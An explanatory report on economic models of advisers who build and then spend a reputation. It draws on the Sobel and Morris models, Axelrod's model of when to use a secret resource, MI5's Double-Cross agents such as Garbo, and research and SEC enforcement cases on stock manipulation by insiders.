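Morris compares this guest with one who knows nothing about the Friday dinner when she plans the wedding. For example, the guest's sister, who has the same tastes, might choose the wedding menu without having heard how the dinner went. The waiter would then have no reason to manage his reputation at the dinner. A record has three effects, and the first two help the guest.

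The *discipline effect* is that a biased adviser sometimes gives honest advice to protect his reputation. A salesman who would otherwise recommend fish every night recommends lamb on some of the nights when he thinks lamb is better.

The *sorting effect* lets her learn about the waiter's type and use that knowledge at the wedding. In the worked example, with a wedding stake of 10, this reduces her expected loss there from about 2.29 to 2.25. The reduction is small because she can learn little about a waiter who is often wrong from a single report.

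The *political correctness effect* is the harm done when a loyal adviser holds back his real opinion.

Any of the three effects can outweigh the others. If the dinner matters more than the wedding, there is an equilibrium in which loyal waiters are honest both times, so the third effect disappears and keeping a record can only help. If the wedding matters enough to cause babbling at the dinner, the record no longer disciplines or sorts the waiters, so the first two effects disappear, and the guest loses any honest advice she would have had on Friday. She would then do better to promise to forget the dinner, provided the waiters could believe her.

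Morris considers whether a longer relationship would solve the problem by studying a game that never ends, and his answer is mixed. Suppose biased waiters say "fish" every night, and a loyal waiter with a very poor reputation believes the fish is good. A false "lamb" would clear him immediately. Honesty would also clear him, but only on the first night he believes the lamb is good. The lie therefore helps him only on the fish nights before then. There is a 1/2 chance of at least one more such night, a 1/4 chance of at least two, and so on. These chances add up to one, so on average the lie gains him one extra dinner at which she would believe him.

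With squared losses, a very patient waiter in the restaurant would not falsely say "lamb" now just to have one "fish" believed later. Morris shows that such a lie is worthwhile under some other ways of valuing mistakes, even when the loyal adviser cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. When the stakes vary between decisions, advice on a sufficiently unimportant one still conveys no information in the equilibria he studies, where a better reputation is always worth more.

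### Proof that costs something

An adviser may want to look competent as well as loyal, and this can also make his record a less reliable sign of loyalty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) distinguishes models like Morris's from a larger group in which experts want to seem well informed. Those experts commonly slant their reports towards what the listener already believes, though in some of the models they do the reverse. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), wanting to seem able distorts what experts do because people judge them by observed outcomes, though incentives over a longer career can offset the distortion. A run of sensible, uncontroversial advice may therefore come from a loyal expert, a disloyal one who is waiting, or a mediocre one who has learned to say what the listener expects.

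Morris describes two changes that would let a loyal adviser prove more. One is to make him dislike saying what he believes to be false, even when nobody is listening. His dislike of falsely saying "lamb" then doesn't weaken as guests stop believing him when he says it, so the two types are more likely to behave differently.

The other is to let him act instead of talk. Suppose the guest hands the waiter the menu and tells him to order for her. A loyal waiter who cares enough about his reputation can prove his loyalty by ordering so little fish that no biased waiter would give up the sales to copy him. But the guest then sometimes gets a worse meal, because on some of those nights the fish was the better dish.

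## When is a reputation worth spending?

A disloyal adviser weighs what he can gain by lying today against what the listener's trust will be worth to him later. He has to mark that later value down, because he may be impatient and because he may lose her trust, or lose her as a listener, in the meantime. Let V be what her trust will be worth to him at the next decision, beyond what a known enemy would get, and let b be the fraction of it that remains after the markdown. He lies if

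gain from lying today > b × V.

Suppose a lie would gain the waiter 4 tonight, and the guest's trust will be worth 10 to him next Friday. If he is patient and she is certain to come back, he tells the truth. If there is only a 30% chance that she will come back, the 10 is worth 3 to him tonight, and he lies. He also lies if she is certain to return but there is a 70% chance that a colleague will have told her about him by then. A relationship near its end and a reputation that may not last therefore have the same effect, lowering the expected value of her trust. A rare large stake, such as the wedding, instead raises what he can gain today.

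### Waiting for a large enough stake

The waiter knows the date of the wedding, but a government with a spy in the enemy's confidence seldom knows when the decisive battle will come, and it may lose the spy while it waits. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats this as a general problem of when to use resources that a government risks revealing by using them, such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons.

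He illustrated it with a die. The average winnings he reports fit a game in which the player rolls, then either takes twice the roll in dollars and stops, or pays the amount of the roll to try again. A player who always stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. The best plan is to hold out for a three or more, which wins $8.25 on average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays more while waiting than the six is worth. The payments are like the good dinners that a disloyal waiter has to serve a guest while waiting for his chance.

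In the full model, the owner of the resource knows today's stake and how likely each size of stake is in future, but not when a large one will come. His best plan is to set a threshold and use the resource the first time a stake reaches it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, restated the model with two probabilities. *Persistence* is the chance that the resource will still work next time if he leaves it alone, and *stealth* is the chance that it will still work if he uses it. If w is the discount on the future and V is the value of the resource, their formula implies that he should use it when

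stake > w × (persistence − stealth) × V.

One lie permanently exposes Sobel's adviser, so his stealth is zero. The condition then becomes the one at the start of this section, with b = w × persistence.

For a worked example, suppose that stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a lie gains the whole stake. Let x be the threshold, which equals b × V. With probability x the stake is too small, and the adviser waits, which is worth x to him. Otherwise he lies and gains, on average, the midpoint between x and 1. So

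V = x × x + (1 − x) × (1 + x)/2 = (1 + x²)/2.

Substituting this into x = b × V gives bx² − 2x + b = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

x = (1 − √(1 − b²)) / b.

| b | Threshold (x) | Share of decisions that reach it | Chance that he lies before the listener finds him out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 73% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 37% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 13% | 94% |

With b at 0.99, the adviser is honest about any decision in the lower 87% of the range, and a listener who tested him only on those would find nothing wrong. The last column assumes that b consists entirely of the risk of exposure. On that assumption, with b at 0.9, about one time in seven the listener finds him out before he has used his reputation, even if he follows the best plan.

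The risk that matters is the risk of not lasting until the next decision. Axelrod notes that a fixed yearly risk therefore leaves less reason for patience in peacetime, when important events are far apart. If a spy has a 90% chance of lasting a year and nothing else makes him impatient, his threshold is about 0.88 if decisions come every month but only 0.51 if they come every two years.

Very unequal stakes favour waiting. Suppose a die again sets the stakes, with b at 0.9, no reward for waiting itself and a resource that works only once. If the faces are worth 1 to 6, the owner should use the resource on a 5 or a 6. If they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, he should pass up even a 16 and wait for the 32, although he has a one in three chance of losing the resource before the 32 comes up. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are more like the second die, because the most important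 events matter far more than typical ones.

If the stakes are always the same, an enemy gains nothing by waiting and should lie at once. Axelrod nevertheless recommends giving the stages of a treaty roughly equal stakes, so that cheating never becomes worthwhile for either side. His advice makes sense because both parties to a treaty can benefit from each stage they complete, whereas Sobel's enemy loses from every honest report.

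Axelrod also assumes that the owner's actions don't affect the stakes. But in Bils, Judd and Smith's spy model, waiting can improve the opportunity because the target becomes less guarded. A government that has broken an enemy's code has a similar reason to leave some of what it learns unused. Some writers have claimed that Britain let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to protect its codebreaking, though Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

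In the threshold calculations, the victim suspects nothing, so a lie gains the full stake, however large. A listener who had worked out the threshold would follow advice on smaller matters and ignore it on larger ones. Sobel's listener is wary in this way, which is why a bigger wedding added so little to a disloyal waiter's earnings. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when the stakes are high enough, it can seem that nothing ought to be trusted. Axelrod replied that something has to be trusted even then. He suspected that leaders are most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

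### How Britain built up its double agents

During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 caught German spies in Britain and persuaded many of them to keep reporting to Germany under its control. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved their reports. In his internal history, written in 1945 and published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), he compares the agents to shares in a doubtful gold mine. The investor can sell for a small profit when the price first rises, or hold on for a fortune and risk losing everything.

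In this report's terms, each agent was a disloyal adviser working for MI5, and the listener was German intelligence, mainly the Abwehr, the military service. HistoryNet quotes an early British statement that the aim was "to mislead the enemy on a big scale at the appropriate moment". Until then, the Germans had to believe the agents, so the agents had to send them a great deal of true information.

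From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, which forms a double cross, met every week to decide which facts to release. If the Germans asked about an aircraft that an agent could easily have seen, he had to give some answer or lose their trust. The committee weighed the harm the answer might do against what the agent might achieve later. MI5 also had the agents behave like real spies. If the Germans wanted a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there to look, so that the report contained what a spy could have found out.

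Masterman calls a new agent a liability, but he thinks the total harm was fairly small because many agents established themselves without giving away anything especially secret. MI5 could reduce the harm further by sending true information too late to be useful. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how the service did this with its most famous agent, Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who had got the Germans to recruit him because he wanted to work for Britain. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, and the Germans believed all of them were real.

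Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote that one of his sub-agents had seen a convoy leave the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and called his last reports "magnificent".

Garbo's letter gave the Germans a true report that arrived too late to use. They rewarded its accuracy, although a loyal agent's warning would also have had to arrive early. The waiter in Sobel's game cannot build a reputation on useless truths, because his guest gets a good dinner each time he tells the truth.

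MI5 also had to resist pressure to use its agents too soon. Masterman says a naval officer would want to use an agent immediately if it might save a ship. He describes one case that the British gave up for a short run of useful intelligence, so they no longer had it when it could have been of great value to the deception over the D-Day invasion of Normandy.

### What Garbo's reputation bought

MI5 expected to use up most of its agents on the invasion of France. By the spring of 1944, the Germans could see that the Allies would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. The agents had to make the Germans expect the attack later and further east than it would come. After the Normandy landings, the agents were to suggest that a heavier attack on the Pas de Calais would follow.

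They mostly did this by reporting where army units were, mixing real units with invented ones, and leaving German staff officers to draw the conclusion themselves, rather than by making predictions. A German map from mid-May, which the Allies later captured, showed that the Germans had accepted the false picture.

Garbo then arranged to give the Germans a true warning of the invasion. On 5 June he told his German contacts to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report that troops near Southampton had received equipment for a crossing, including vomit bags, and seemed about to leave for France. The Germans would have had only a few hours' warning before the troops came ashore. But their radio operator missed the appointment, and they did not realize what they had missed until the day after the invasion. Garbo scolded them for negligence and came out with more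 credibility than before.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, he sent a long report and asked the Germans to pass it to their High Command. He claimed there had been 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when the true figure was about 50. He pointed out that the army group in south-east England, supposedly under General Patton, had not moved, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion before the main attack on the Pas de Calais.

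The effect of this message is uncertain. Two German armoured divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais immediately afterwards. Masterman estimates that about seven divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight after D-Day, while MI5 says that 21 divisions stayed there throughout July and August. These figures measure different things, and neither shows what the Germans would have done without Garbo.

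His message may have mainly confirmed a mistake the Germans were already making. On the same day, the Japanese military attaché in Berlin told Tokyo to expect a landing near Calais and Dunkirk, and Field Marshal Rommel told the German army in Normandy that the High Command expected one further up the coast. Hitler had thought the Pas de Calais the most likely target all along. The agents had encouraged that belief for months, but so had false radio traffic and dummy landing craft.

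### Why the lie did not expose him

MI5 had expected the Germans to see through its agents after the invasion. According to Masterman, the deception exposed none of them, and the Germans thought more highly than before of those who had played the leading parts. In July they told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

The second invasion never came, but that did not prove Garbo had lied, because the Allies could have planned it and then changed their minds. The Germans apparently believed that the Allies had dropped the attack because Normandy went better than expected. Meanwhile, the Germans took prisoners from real units that the agents had reported in England. Each confirmed report made them more confident about the units they could not check, including the invented ones.

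So MI5 had planned as if the agents' stealth were close to zero, when it was actually high. If MI5 had known this, it could have used them sooner and more often. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, stakes run from 1 to 6 and persistence is 0.8. The owner of the resource should wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 0.1, but use it every time if stealth is 0.7. Masterman similarly thought that MI5 had wasted opportunities by being too cautious, because for years it could not believe that it controlled every German agent in Britain.

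Some officials wanted to close the system in the summer of 1944 because its most important work seemed to be over. MI5 kept it going and found two important uses for it that nobody had foreseen. When German rockets began to hit London, the agents reported real explosions in the centre but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The Germans knew when each rocket should have landed, so they mistook the short shots for hits. They reduced their range, and in early 1945 the average point of impact moved east, away from central London, by about two miles a week for four weeks.

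The other use was at sea, where an agent known as Tate reported minefields that did not exist. MI5 strengthened his story by letting him report real U-boat sinkings, though mines had not caused them. Then a U-boat happened to strike a mine in the general area of his imaginary minefields, and the Germans closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines. If MI5 had assumed in 1944 that the largest stake had passed, it would have undervalued the trust its agents still had.

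### Deceiving an enemy who expects it

German commanders expected the Allies to try to mislead them. They could have ignored mere claims from a known enemy, but armies also deceive each other by moving troops, who are then unavailable to fight where they are needed. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides his forces between two targets, one of which matters more to him. The defender sees an imperfect sign of where the larger force is. He cannot ignore it, because if he did, the attacker would stop feinting and the sign would point to the real target.

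If the sign is unreliable, the attacker always sends most of his force to the real target and a small part to the decoy. Hendricks and McAfee give the Normandy invasion as an example. If the sign is reliable, a small feint is useless, so the attacker sometimes sends everything to the real target and sometimes sends more than half of his force to the decoy.

Suppose that only one target matters and each side has a force of 1. The attacker's result is the size of his force at that target minus the defender's. If the sign is almost worthless, the attacker needs only a tiny feint and a cautious defender splits his force evenly, so the attacker comes out about 1/2 ahead. If the sign is almost perfect, the defender sends 3/4 of his force where it points. An attack with the whole force then meets 3/4, while an attack with just under half meets 1/4 because the sign points to the other target. Either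 way, the attacker comes out about 1/4 ahead.

The attacker does worst between these extremes. His advantage disappears when the chance that the sign points to a target equals the share of his force he sends there. A clearer sign hurts him up to that point but helps him beyond it, because he can then produce a convincing false sign with fewer troops. Axelrod had also suggested that better observation might make deception easier.

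In 1944 the Allies used some messages that took few resources and others that took many. Garbo's reports took little more than time and ingenuity, but Hendricks and McAfee say that the Allies also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

### Luck and forgotten failures

The British came close to losing their agents' reputation before they could use it. An internee who had probably learned about one of the agents returned to Germany in an exchange. A freelance known as Ostro sold the Germans invented reports from England, and he might have named Normandy by accident. German intelligence officers who wanted to defect were also a danger, because they would naturally tell the British about Garbo, and if Garbo then kept reporting, the Germans would realise that he worked for Britain.

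Early in May 1944 the British learned that the Germans had lured one of their own officers, known as Artist, out of Portugal and taken him to Germany. Artist knew that Tricycle, an important agent, was working for the British, so MI5 had to shut down Tricycle's group just before the invasion. Masterman thought that a few more months of delay would probably have ended the whole system. The worked example assumes a constant b, but here the risk of exposure was rising as the key decision approached, and an owner in that position should lower his threshold.

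Abwehr officers made exposure less likely, because each officer's prestige depended on the agents he ran, which gave him a reason to defend them against doubters. The British also intercepted German messages and could see which reports Berlin believed, whereas the waiter can only guess what his guest thinks of him. Masterman described these conditions as extraordinary good fortune and did not expect them to occur again.

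The Germans tried the same kind of deception on Moscow. In 1942 they captured members of a Soviet spy network they called the Red Orchestra and used its radios to send Moscow messages under German control. The network's leader in France, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate after his arrest and escaped in September 1943. In his memoirs he claimed that he had smuggled out a warning to Moscow early that year, which kept the operation from fully succeeding. He had good reason to say so, since he had to explain his months of apparent collaboration. But the danger was real for anyone using captured spies. Masterman warns that an agent who has changed sides to save his life may later regret it, and that an enemy who sees through an agent can work out the true plan by reading his messages in reverse.

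The famous cases are poor evidence of how often such deceptions succeed. Masterman admits that nobody will know how many promising agents MI5 turned away or dropped. At the beginning of 1944 it had about twenty channels to the Germans, and a year later only six were active. He wanted to publish his history partly because he hoped a success story would restore confidence in the secret services. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the author John Bryden's complaint that, apart from a few sceptics, people accepted Masterman's account without question. Deceptions that fail early rarely become well known, and the victims of the most successful ones may never find out. Masterman wondered whether the Germans had fooled the British in the same way, and did not think the British had been clever enough to rule it out.

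## How can an insider keep misleading a market?

Garbo kept his reputation after his largest lie because the Germans could attribute the missing invasion to a change of plan. People who give share tips always have a similar excuse, because honest forecasts are often wrong. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Bénabou and Laroque added honest mistakes to Sobel's game and concluded that a disloyal insider can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

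The insider could be a company director, a financial journalist or someone who writes an investment newsletter. He is the adviser, and the investors who hear him are the listener. He makes money when he knows that a share's price is too high or too low. So although he bears the investors no grudge, his interests conflict with those of people who want accurate prices as much as the disloyal waiter's conflict with his guest's.

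### What an announcement does to the price

In each round, the insider gets a new noisy signal about a share, makes a public announcement, and trades after the price responds. Later everyone learns what the share was worth, compares that with the announcement, and revises their opinion of the insider. Gelsomini notes in *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* that the share in this model has only two possible values and that the rounds go on forever. A loyal insider always reports his signal truthfully. According to Barbosa's *Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (2011), a disloyal insider occasionally misreports his signal and refrains from doing so the rest of the time to protect his reputation.

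The numbers below come from a simplified version of the model and are not the authors' own. A share will be worth 1 or 0, with equal odds. The insider's signal is right 80% of the time. Investors set the price at what they expect the share to be worth, and the insider then buys or sells one share without moving the price further. Gelsomini reports that Bénabou and Laroque justify this last assumption by citing earlier research in which a large trader can limit how much his orders reveal.

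Let q be the chance that the announcement matches the signal. As with the waiter's advice, q = r + (1 − r) × t. An announcement that matches the signal is right 80% of the time, and one that inverts it is right 20% of the time, so

price after "good" = 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6 × q.

The price after "bad" is 1 minus the price after "good". If investors believe the insider completely, his announcement moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 after "good" or 0.20 after "bad". If they think he is as likely to invert his signal as to report it truthfully, the price stays at 0.50.

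Suppose an insider's reputation is 0.90 and investors expect a disloyal insider always to invert his signal. Then q is 0.9, and the price goes to 0.74 after "good" and 0.26 after "bad". A disloyal insider who sees a good signal expects the share to be worth 0.80. If he announces "good", he buys at 0.74 and expects to make 0.06, but if he announces "bad", he buys at 0.26 and expects to make 0.54.

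In general he makes 0.6 × (1 − q) by telling the truth and 0.6 × q by lying. The more investors believe him, the less he earns from honesty, because an honest announcement puts his information into the price before he can trade on it. The difference is 0.48 in this example, and the formula for the waiter gives the same amount for a stake of 1 when the listener thinks the advice has a 74% chance of being true.

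Exposure would not ruin him either. If nobody listened to him, the price would stay at 0.50 and he could still make 0.30 each round by trading quietly on his signal. Credibility adds the other 0.24 when his reputation is 0.90.

### What one wrong call costs him

Investors see only that a call was wrong, not whether the insider lied, and a loyal insider is also wrong one time in five.

Suppose 90 of 100 insiders are loyal, the other 10 always invert their signals, and signals are right 80% of the time. In one round, 72 loyal insiders are right and 18 are wrong, while 8 disloyal insiders are wrong and 2 are right because their signals were wrong. Of the 26 insiders who were wrong, 18 are loyal, so a wrong call lowers an insider's reputation from 0.90 to about 0.69. If his next call is right, his reputation returns to exactly 0.90.

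A right call restores exactly the reputation the insider lost with a wrong one, because each right call multiplies the odds that he is loyal by four and each wrong call divides them by four. The odds drop from 9 to 1 down to 2.25 to 1, then return to 9 to 1. Without noise, one wrong call would permanently reduce his reputation to zero.

Sobel's adviser has to save his lie for a time when the stakes are high, but the insider can lie about an ordinary share. He can lose some credibility, win it back and lie again, so he doesn't have to rely on a single decisive lie.

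How long an insider can keep misleading a market depends on how often he lies. The table assumes that each insider starts with a reputation of 0.90 and that investors know how often a disloyal insider inverts his signal, but not whether a particular insider is disloyal.

| Share of signals a disloyal insider inverts | Share of his calls that are wrong | Reputation after one wrong call | Average number of calls before his reputation falls below 1/2 | Lies among those calls |
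|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.69 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.78 | about 12 | about 6 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.87 | more than 200 | more than 20 |

An insider who lies one time in ten looks almost like a loyal one with slightly worse luck, and investors need hundreds of announcements to tell the two apart. But nine times in ten he announces honestly and spoils his own trade, so he averages only about 0.06 a round, compared with 0.30 if he kept quiet and traded on his signal. He would lie this rarely only if he expected a much larger gain later.

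Noise also hurts loyal insiders. If disloyal insiders always invert their signals and investors start out 90% sure that an insider is loyal, a loyal insider has about a 1 in 16 chance that a bad run will at some point make investors think he is probably disloyal.

### When he invests in the truth

By lying, a disloyal insider gains 0.6 × (2q − 1) today. He also raises the chance that his call will prove wrong from 20% to 80%, an increase of 0.6. Since 0.6 appears on both sides, it cancels, and he lies if

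2q − 1 > value of his reputation after a right call − its value after a wrong call,

where he marks the right-hand side down for impatience and for the risk of losing his audience.

The disloyal insider's choice can be solved by hand if he has just one more announcement to make after this one, about a share that matters equally. In equilibrium he tells the truth about the first share a third of the time if his reputation is 0.25, about one time in seven if it is 0.5, and never if it is above about 0.61. When few people believe him, his announcement hardly moves the price, so he gives up little profit by telling the truth to build his reputation. He exploits that reputation when it is high, and at 0.90 he always lies, as investors in the earlier example expected.

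A larger prize makes the insider more honest, as it does the waiter. If the second share matters 20 times as much as the first, an insider with a reputation of 0.90 tells the truth about the first share about three-quarters of the time. If his signal were perfect, he would always tell the truth about it, because a lie would gain him at most 1 and lose him 8 later.

When the signal is noisy, no prize is large enough to make a disloyal insider completely honest. If investors expected every disloyal insider to tell the truth this month, they would attribute a wrong call to bad luck. Lying wouldn't hurt his reputation, so he would lie. The deceptive tactic in its pure form therefore can't be an equilibrium here, although it sometimes can in Sobel's game.

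### Do investors ever find out?

The same reasoning applies to a long series of announcements. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees only an unreliable sign of what the player has done. Some players always behave well by nature, while others do so only to protect a reputation. The paper shows that players of the second kind cannot keep that reputation for ever unless behaving well would have suited them anyway.

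They explain that once an opponent has a fairly settled opinion of the player, one more piece of evidence hardly changes it, so one small lapse does the player almost no harm. But over time the lapses add up to overwhelming evidence. They mention in a note that Bénabou and Laroque's insider also eventually reveals his type, at least in equilibria where his behaviour depends only on his current reputation.

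Investors can't be certain at any given date that an insider is disloyal, but over an endless series of announcements a disloyal insider's reputation tends towards zero, because he never stops lying altogether. If investors expected disloyal insiders to invert every signal, ten wrong calls in a row would take an insider's reputation from 0.90 to about 1 in 117,000, but no finite number of wrong calls would take it to zero.

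The distant future may not matter much to an insider with a limited career. Cripps and colleagues point out that their result fits with earlier work showing that a very patient player can expect to profit from a reputation over the game as a whole. The insider profits early, before investors learn that he is disloyal. The result rules out a market that has listened to the same disloyal insider for decades and still knows no more about him than it did at the start.

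### What if insiders change?

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to keep renewing doubt about a player's type. One way is to let the type change. Suppose that each round has a 5% chance that someone new takes over an investment newsletter without the readers noticing, and that 90% of newcomers are loyal. However bad the newsletter's record, its reputation at the start of the next round is then at least 0.045, because a loyal newcomer may have taken over. Even a disloyal writer with a dreadful record can therefore rebuild the newsletter's reputation with a few right calls.

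*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists several later models in which a reputation can last. In some, the player's type changes over time. In others, opponents remember only the recent past, or several long-lived players compete. Short memories seem a natural assumption for a market where new investors keep arriving, but less so when investors can look up a forecaster's full record.

Betrayal can also recur when buyers see exactly what happened in every past sale, as they do in Pei's (2020) *Trust and Betrayals*. Pei drops the assumption that some players are honest by nature. Every seller in his model is tempted to do poor work once a buyer has trusted him, and sellers differ only in how much good work costs them.

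Suppose a buyer gains 1 from good work and loses 4 from bad work. He will buy as long as the chance of good work is at least 80%, so he can be right to trust a seller who does bad work one time in five. In the equilibria Pei constructs, even the seller with the lowest cost of good work sometimes does bad work. A seller with higher costs can therefore do bad work without revealing that his costs are higher, and can rebuild his reputation afterwards.

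For example, suppose a seller earns 1 from a sale, minus the cost of good work, which is 0.2 for one type of seller and 0.6 for the other. If buyers knew that his cost was 0.6, he could average at most 0.40. If they don't know, Pei's formula implies that the same seller can average up to about 0.50 if he is very patient. In both Pei's model and Bénabou and Laroque's, a bad result does not prove disloyalty, because even the best type sometimes produces one. Bénabou and Laroque's loyal insider does so by accident, while Pei's low-cost seller sometimes does so deliberately.

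### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Bénabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to keep prices informative when it is hard to verify whether an insider is truthful. In the simplified version, a disloyal insider makes 0.54 from a lie because he can buy the share at 0.26. If he couldn't trade, he would gain nothing from a false price, so the restriction would remove his motive to lie without anyone having to prove that a particular announcement was false.

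Barbosa objects that the restriction may also remove the insider's reason to say anything. People often publish valuable research for free because they have already bought the shares and want the price to reflect it quickly. Barbosa argues that a manipulated announcement is better for the market than no announcement, as long as investors know how far to trust it. He would therefore support regulation that makes the insider more truthful, but not regulation that silences him.

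The simplified version supports his view, given its assumptions. The average squared gap between the price and the share's final value is 0.25 with no announcement. It falls to 0.19 with an insider whose reputation is 0.90 and who always inverts his signal if he is disloyal, and would fall to 0.16 if every insider were honest. A trading ban would therefore help if it made every insider honest, but it would do more harm than the lies if it silenced them all.

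But this depends on investors judging the odds correctly. Suppose half of all insiders are disloyal but investors believe all of them are loyal. Investors then pay 0.80 after "good", although the announcement is no better than a coin toss, and the average squared error is 0.34. Investors who trust too readily would have been better off if insiders had said nothing. Bénabou and Laroque's case for restrictions is stronger in such a market, so it depends partly on how sophisticated investors are.

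Barbosa instead gives investors a second source of information. His manipulator also trades in a different order, taking a position before making the announcement and closing it once the price has moved. If investors had only his announcement to go on, he would choose whichever one moved the price most, regardless of what he knew, so they could not believe him. But if they do their own research, the price moves further on average when his announcement agrees with what they find. His information and theirs tend to agree because both are about the same share, so he has a reason to tell the truth even if he will make only one announcement and has no reputation to protect.

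In this model, the manipulator would like investors to be well informed and regulators to be strict, since both make his word worth more. The exception is when regulators punish people for a bad record instead of looking for evidence of lying, because an honest insider may then decide that speaking is too dangerous.

If insiders' signals are right only 80% of the time, a regulator who punishes wrong calls can end up punishing loyal insiders. Suppose 90 of 100 insiders are loyal, the other 10 invert every signal, and the regulator fines anyone who gets three or more calls wrong out of five. The regulator would fine about nine of the disloyal insiders but also about five of the loyal ones, so more than a third of those fined would be innocent. A disloyal insider who lied only occasionally would often escape.

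A milder remedy is to make insiders disclose their trades. Bénabou and Laroque discuss whether certified trades would end manipulative announcements, and Gelsomini answers that they may not. A small trader can mislead the market by buying shares, truthfully disclosing the purchase, waiting for others to follow him and then selling. He may do this even when he has no information, because others cannot tell a bluff from an informed purchase.

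Gelsomini also considers the American *short-swing rule*, which makes a company's officers and directors give up any profit from reversing a trade within six months. In his model, the rule stops them from bluffing and makes their disclosures fully informative. It can also prevent useful trades. If a disclosure has pushed the price too high, an insider who sells the shares he bought and discloses the sale would bring the price closer to the true value, but the rule takes away his profit from doing so. The price cannot overshoot in this way in Bénabou and Laroque's model, where the share has only two possible values and the price always lies between them.

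The rule also covers a company's largest shareholders, but it would not cover an outside newsletter writer or an anonymous message-board poster with only a small stake.

### What American enforcement cases show

*Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) provides the largest set of cases for testing these ideas. It identifies 142 cases of stock manipulation in the litigation releases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, from 1990 to 2001. The SEC brought an action in each case, but a court did not necessarily find the accused person liable.

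Most of the cases involved small, rarely traded companies on markets with light disclosure rules, such as the OTC Bulletin Board and the Pink Sheets. The accused were often people whom other investors could expect to be well informed, including company insiders, brokers, underwriters and large shareholders. Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards. The schemes were generally profitable because prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought. Aggarwal and Wu also found that the shares in the SEC cases had higher returns, more trading and larger price swings during the manipulation than a matched sample.

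These results support one of the theory's claims, that a lie works because some people in the liar's position tell the truth. In Aggarwal and Wu's model, an informed person who buys shares may have good news or may be trying to drive up the price. Other traders see prices, trading volumes and rumours but don't know who is buying. They buy too, because the purchase could be based on good news, and the manipulator sells to them.

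In the model, more people searching for information can unexpectedly help the manipulator, because these searchers compete with each other for the shares and raise the price at which the manipulator can sell. Some of the evidence is consistent with this, since prices when manipulators sold were higher for more actively traded shares.

The study gives much less support to the idea that manipulators first earn trust with a truthful record. Its findings cover prices and trading during and just after a scheme, and a single scheme doesn't require such a record. The usual pattern was a *pump-and-dump*, in which someone buys shares, makes them look more attractive and sells. Manipulators can do this by spreading rumours or through a *wash sale*, in which a trader in effect trades with himself to create the appearance of demand. A wash sale doesn't require anyone to believe an announcement.

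According to Aggarwal and Wu, Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, manipulated shares 11 times through messages on Yahoo Finance and made $800,000. His case shows that someone can mislead a market repeatedly, as in Bénabou and Laroque's model. But Aggarwal and Wu don't report that he gave accurate tips first to gain a following, so his case looks more like a series of pump-and-dumps than the use of a reputation he had built. He may have been able to keep doing it just because readers of one message didn't know about the earlier ones.

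Another case they describe, based on reporting by the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, is the manipulation of China Venture Capital Group. The manipulators spent about 5.4 billion renminbi on shares, at one time holding more than half of the company, while coordinating trades among their own accounts and giving false statements to the media. The share price rose from about 10 renminbi in December 1998 to 84 in February 2000 and was back at 15 in January 2001, when the scheme collapsed. This too was a pump-and-dump, but because the manipulators bought so many shares themselves, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from people believing the false statements.

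Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge that their sample leaves out manipulators whom nobody noticed and those whom the SEC investigated without bringing a case, so one could argue that it covers only unskilled manipulators. They think this matters less for their tests of which schemes were most profitable, because it would be odd if manipulators of heavily traded, volatile shares were easier to catch. The omission matters a great deal for Bénabou and Laroque's theory, because an insider who lies one time in ten and looks merely unlucky would be missing from a list of enforcement cases. The scarcity of such insiders in the sample is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

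Nearly all the cases were also attempts to push a price up. Aggarwal and Wu attribute this to restrictions on *short selling*, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Bénabou and Laroque's insider is equally willing to talk a share price up or down. A manipulator who can profit only from a rise is closer to Morris's biased adviser, the salesman who always wants to sell fish.

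### Analysts who nearly always recommend buying

Analysts at investment banks fit the theory better than anonymous promoters in one respect, because they make many recommendations under their own names and investors can look up how those turned out. Their employers may want to win business from the companies the analysts cover. According to figures Barbosa cites from the data company Thomson Financial/First Call, fewer than 1% of analysts' recommendations have historically been "sell" ratings.

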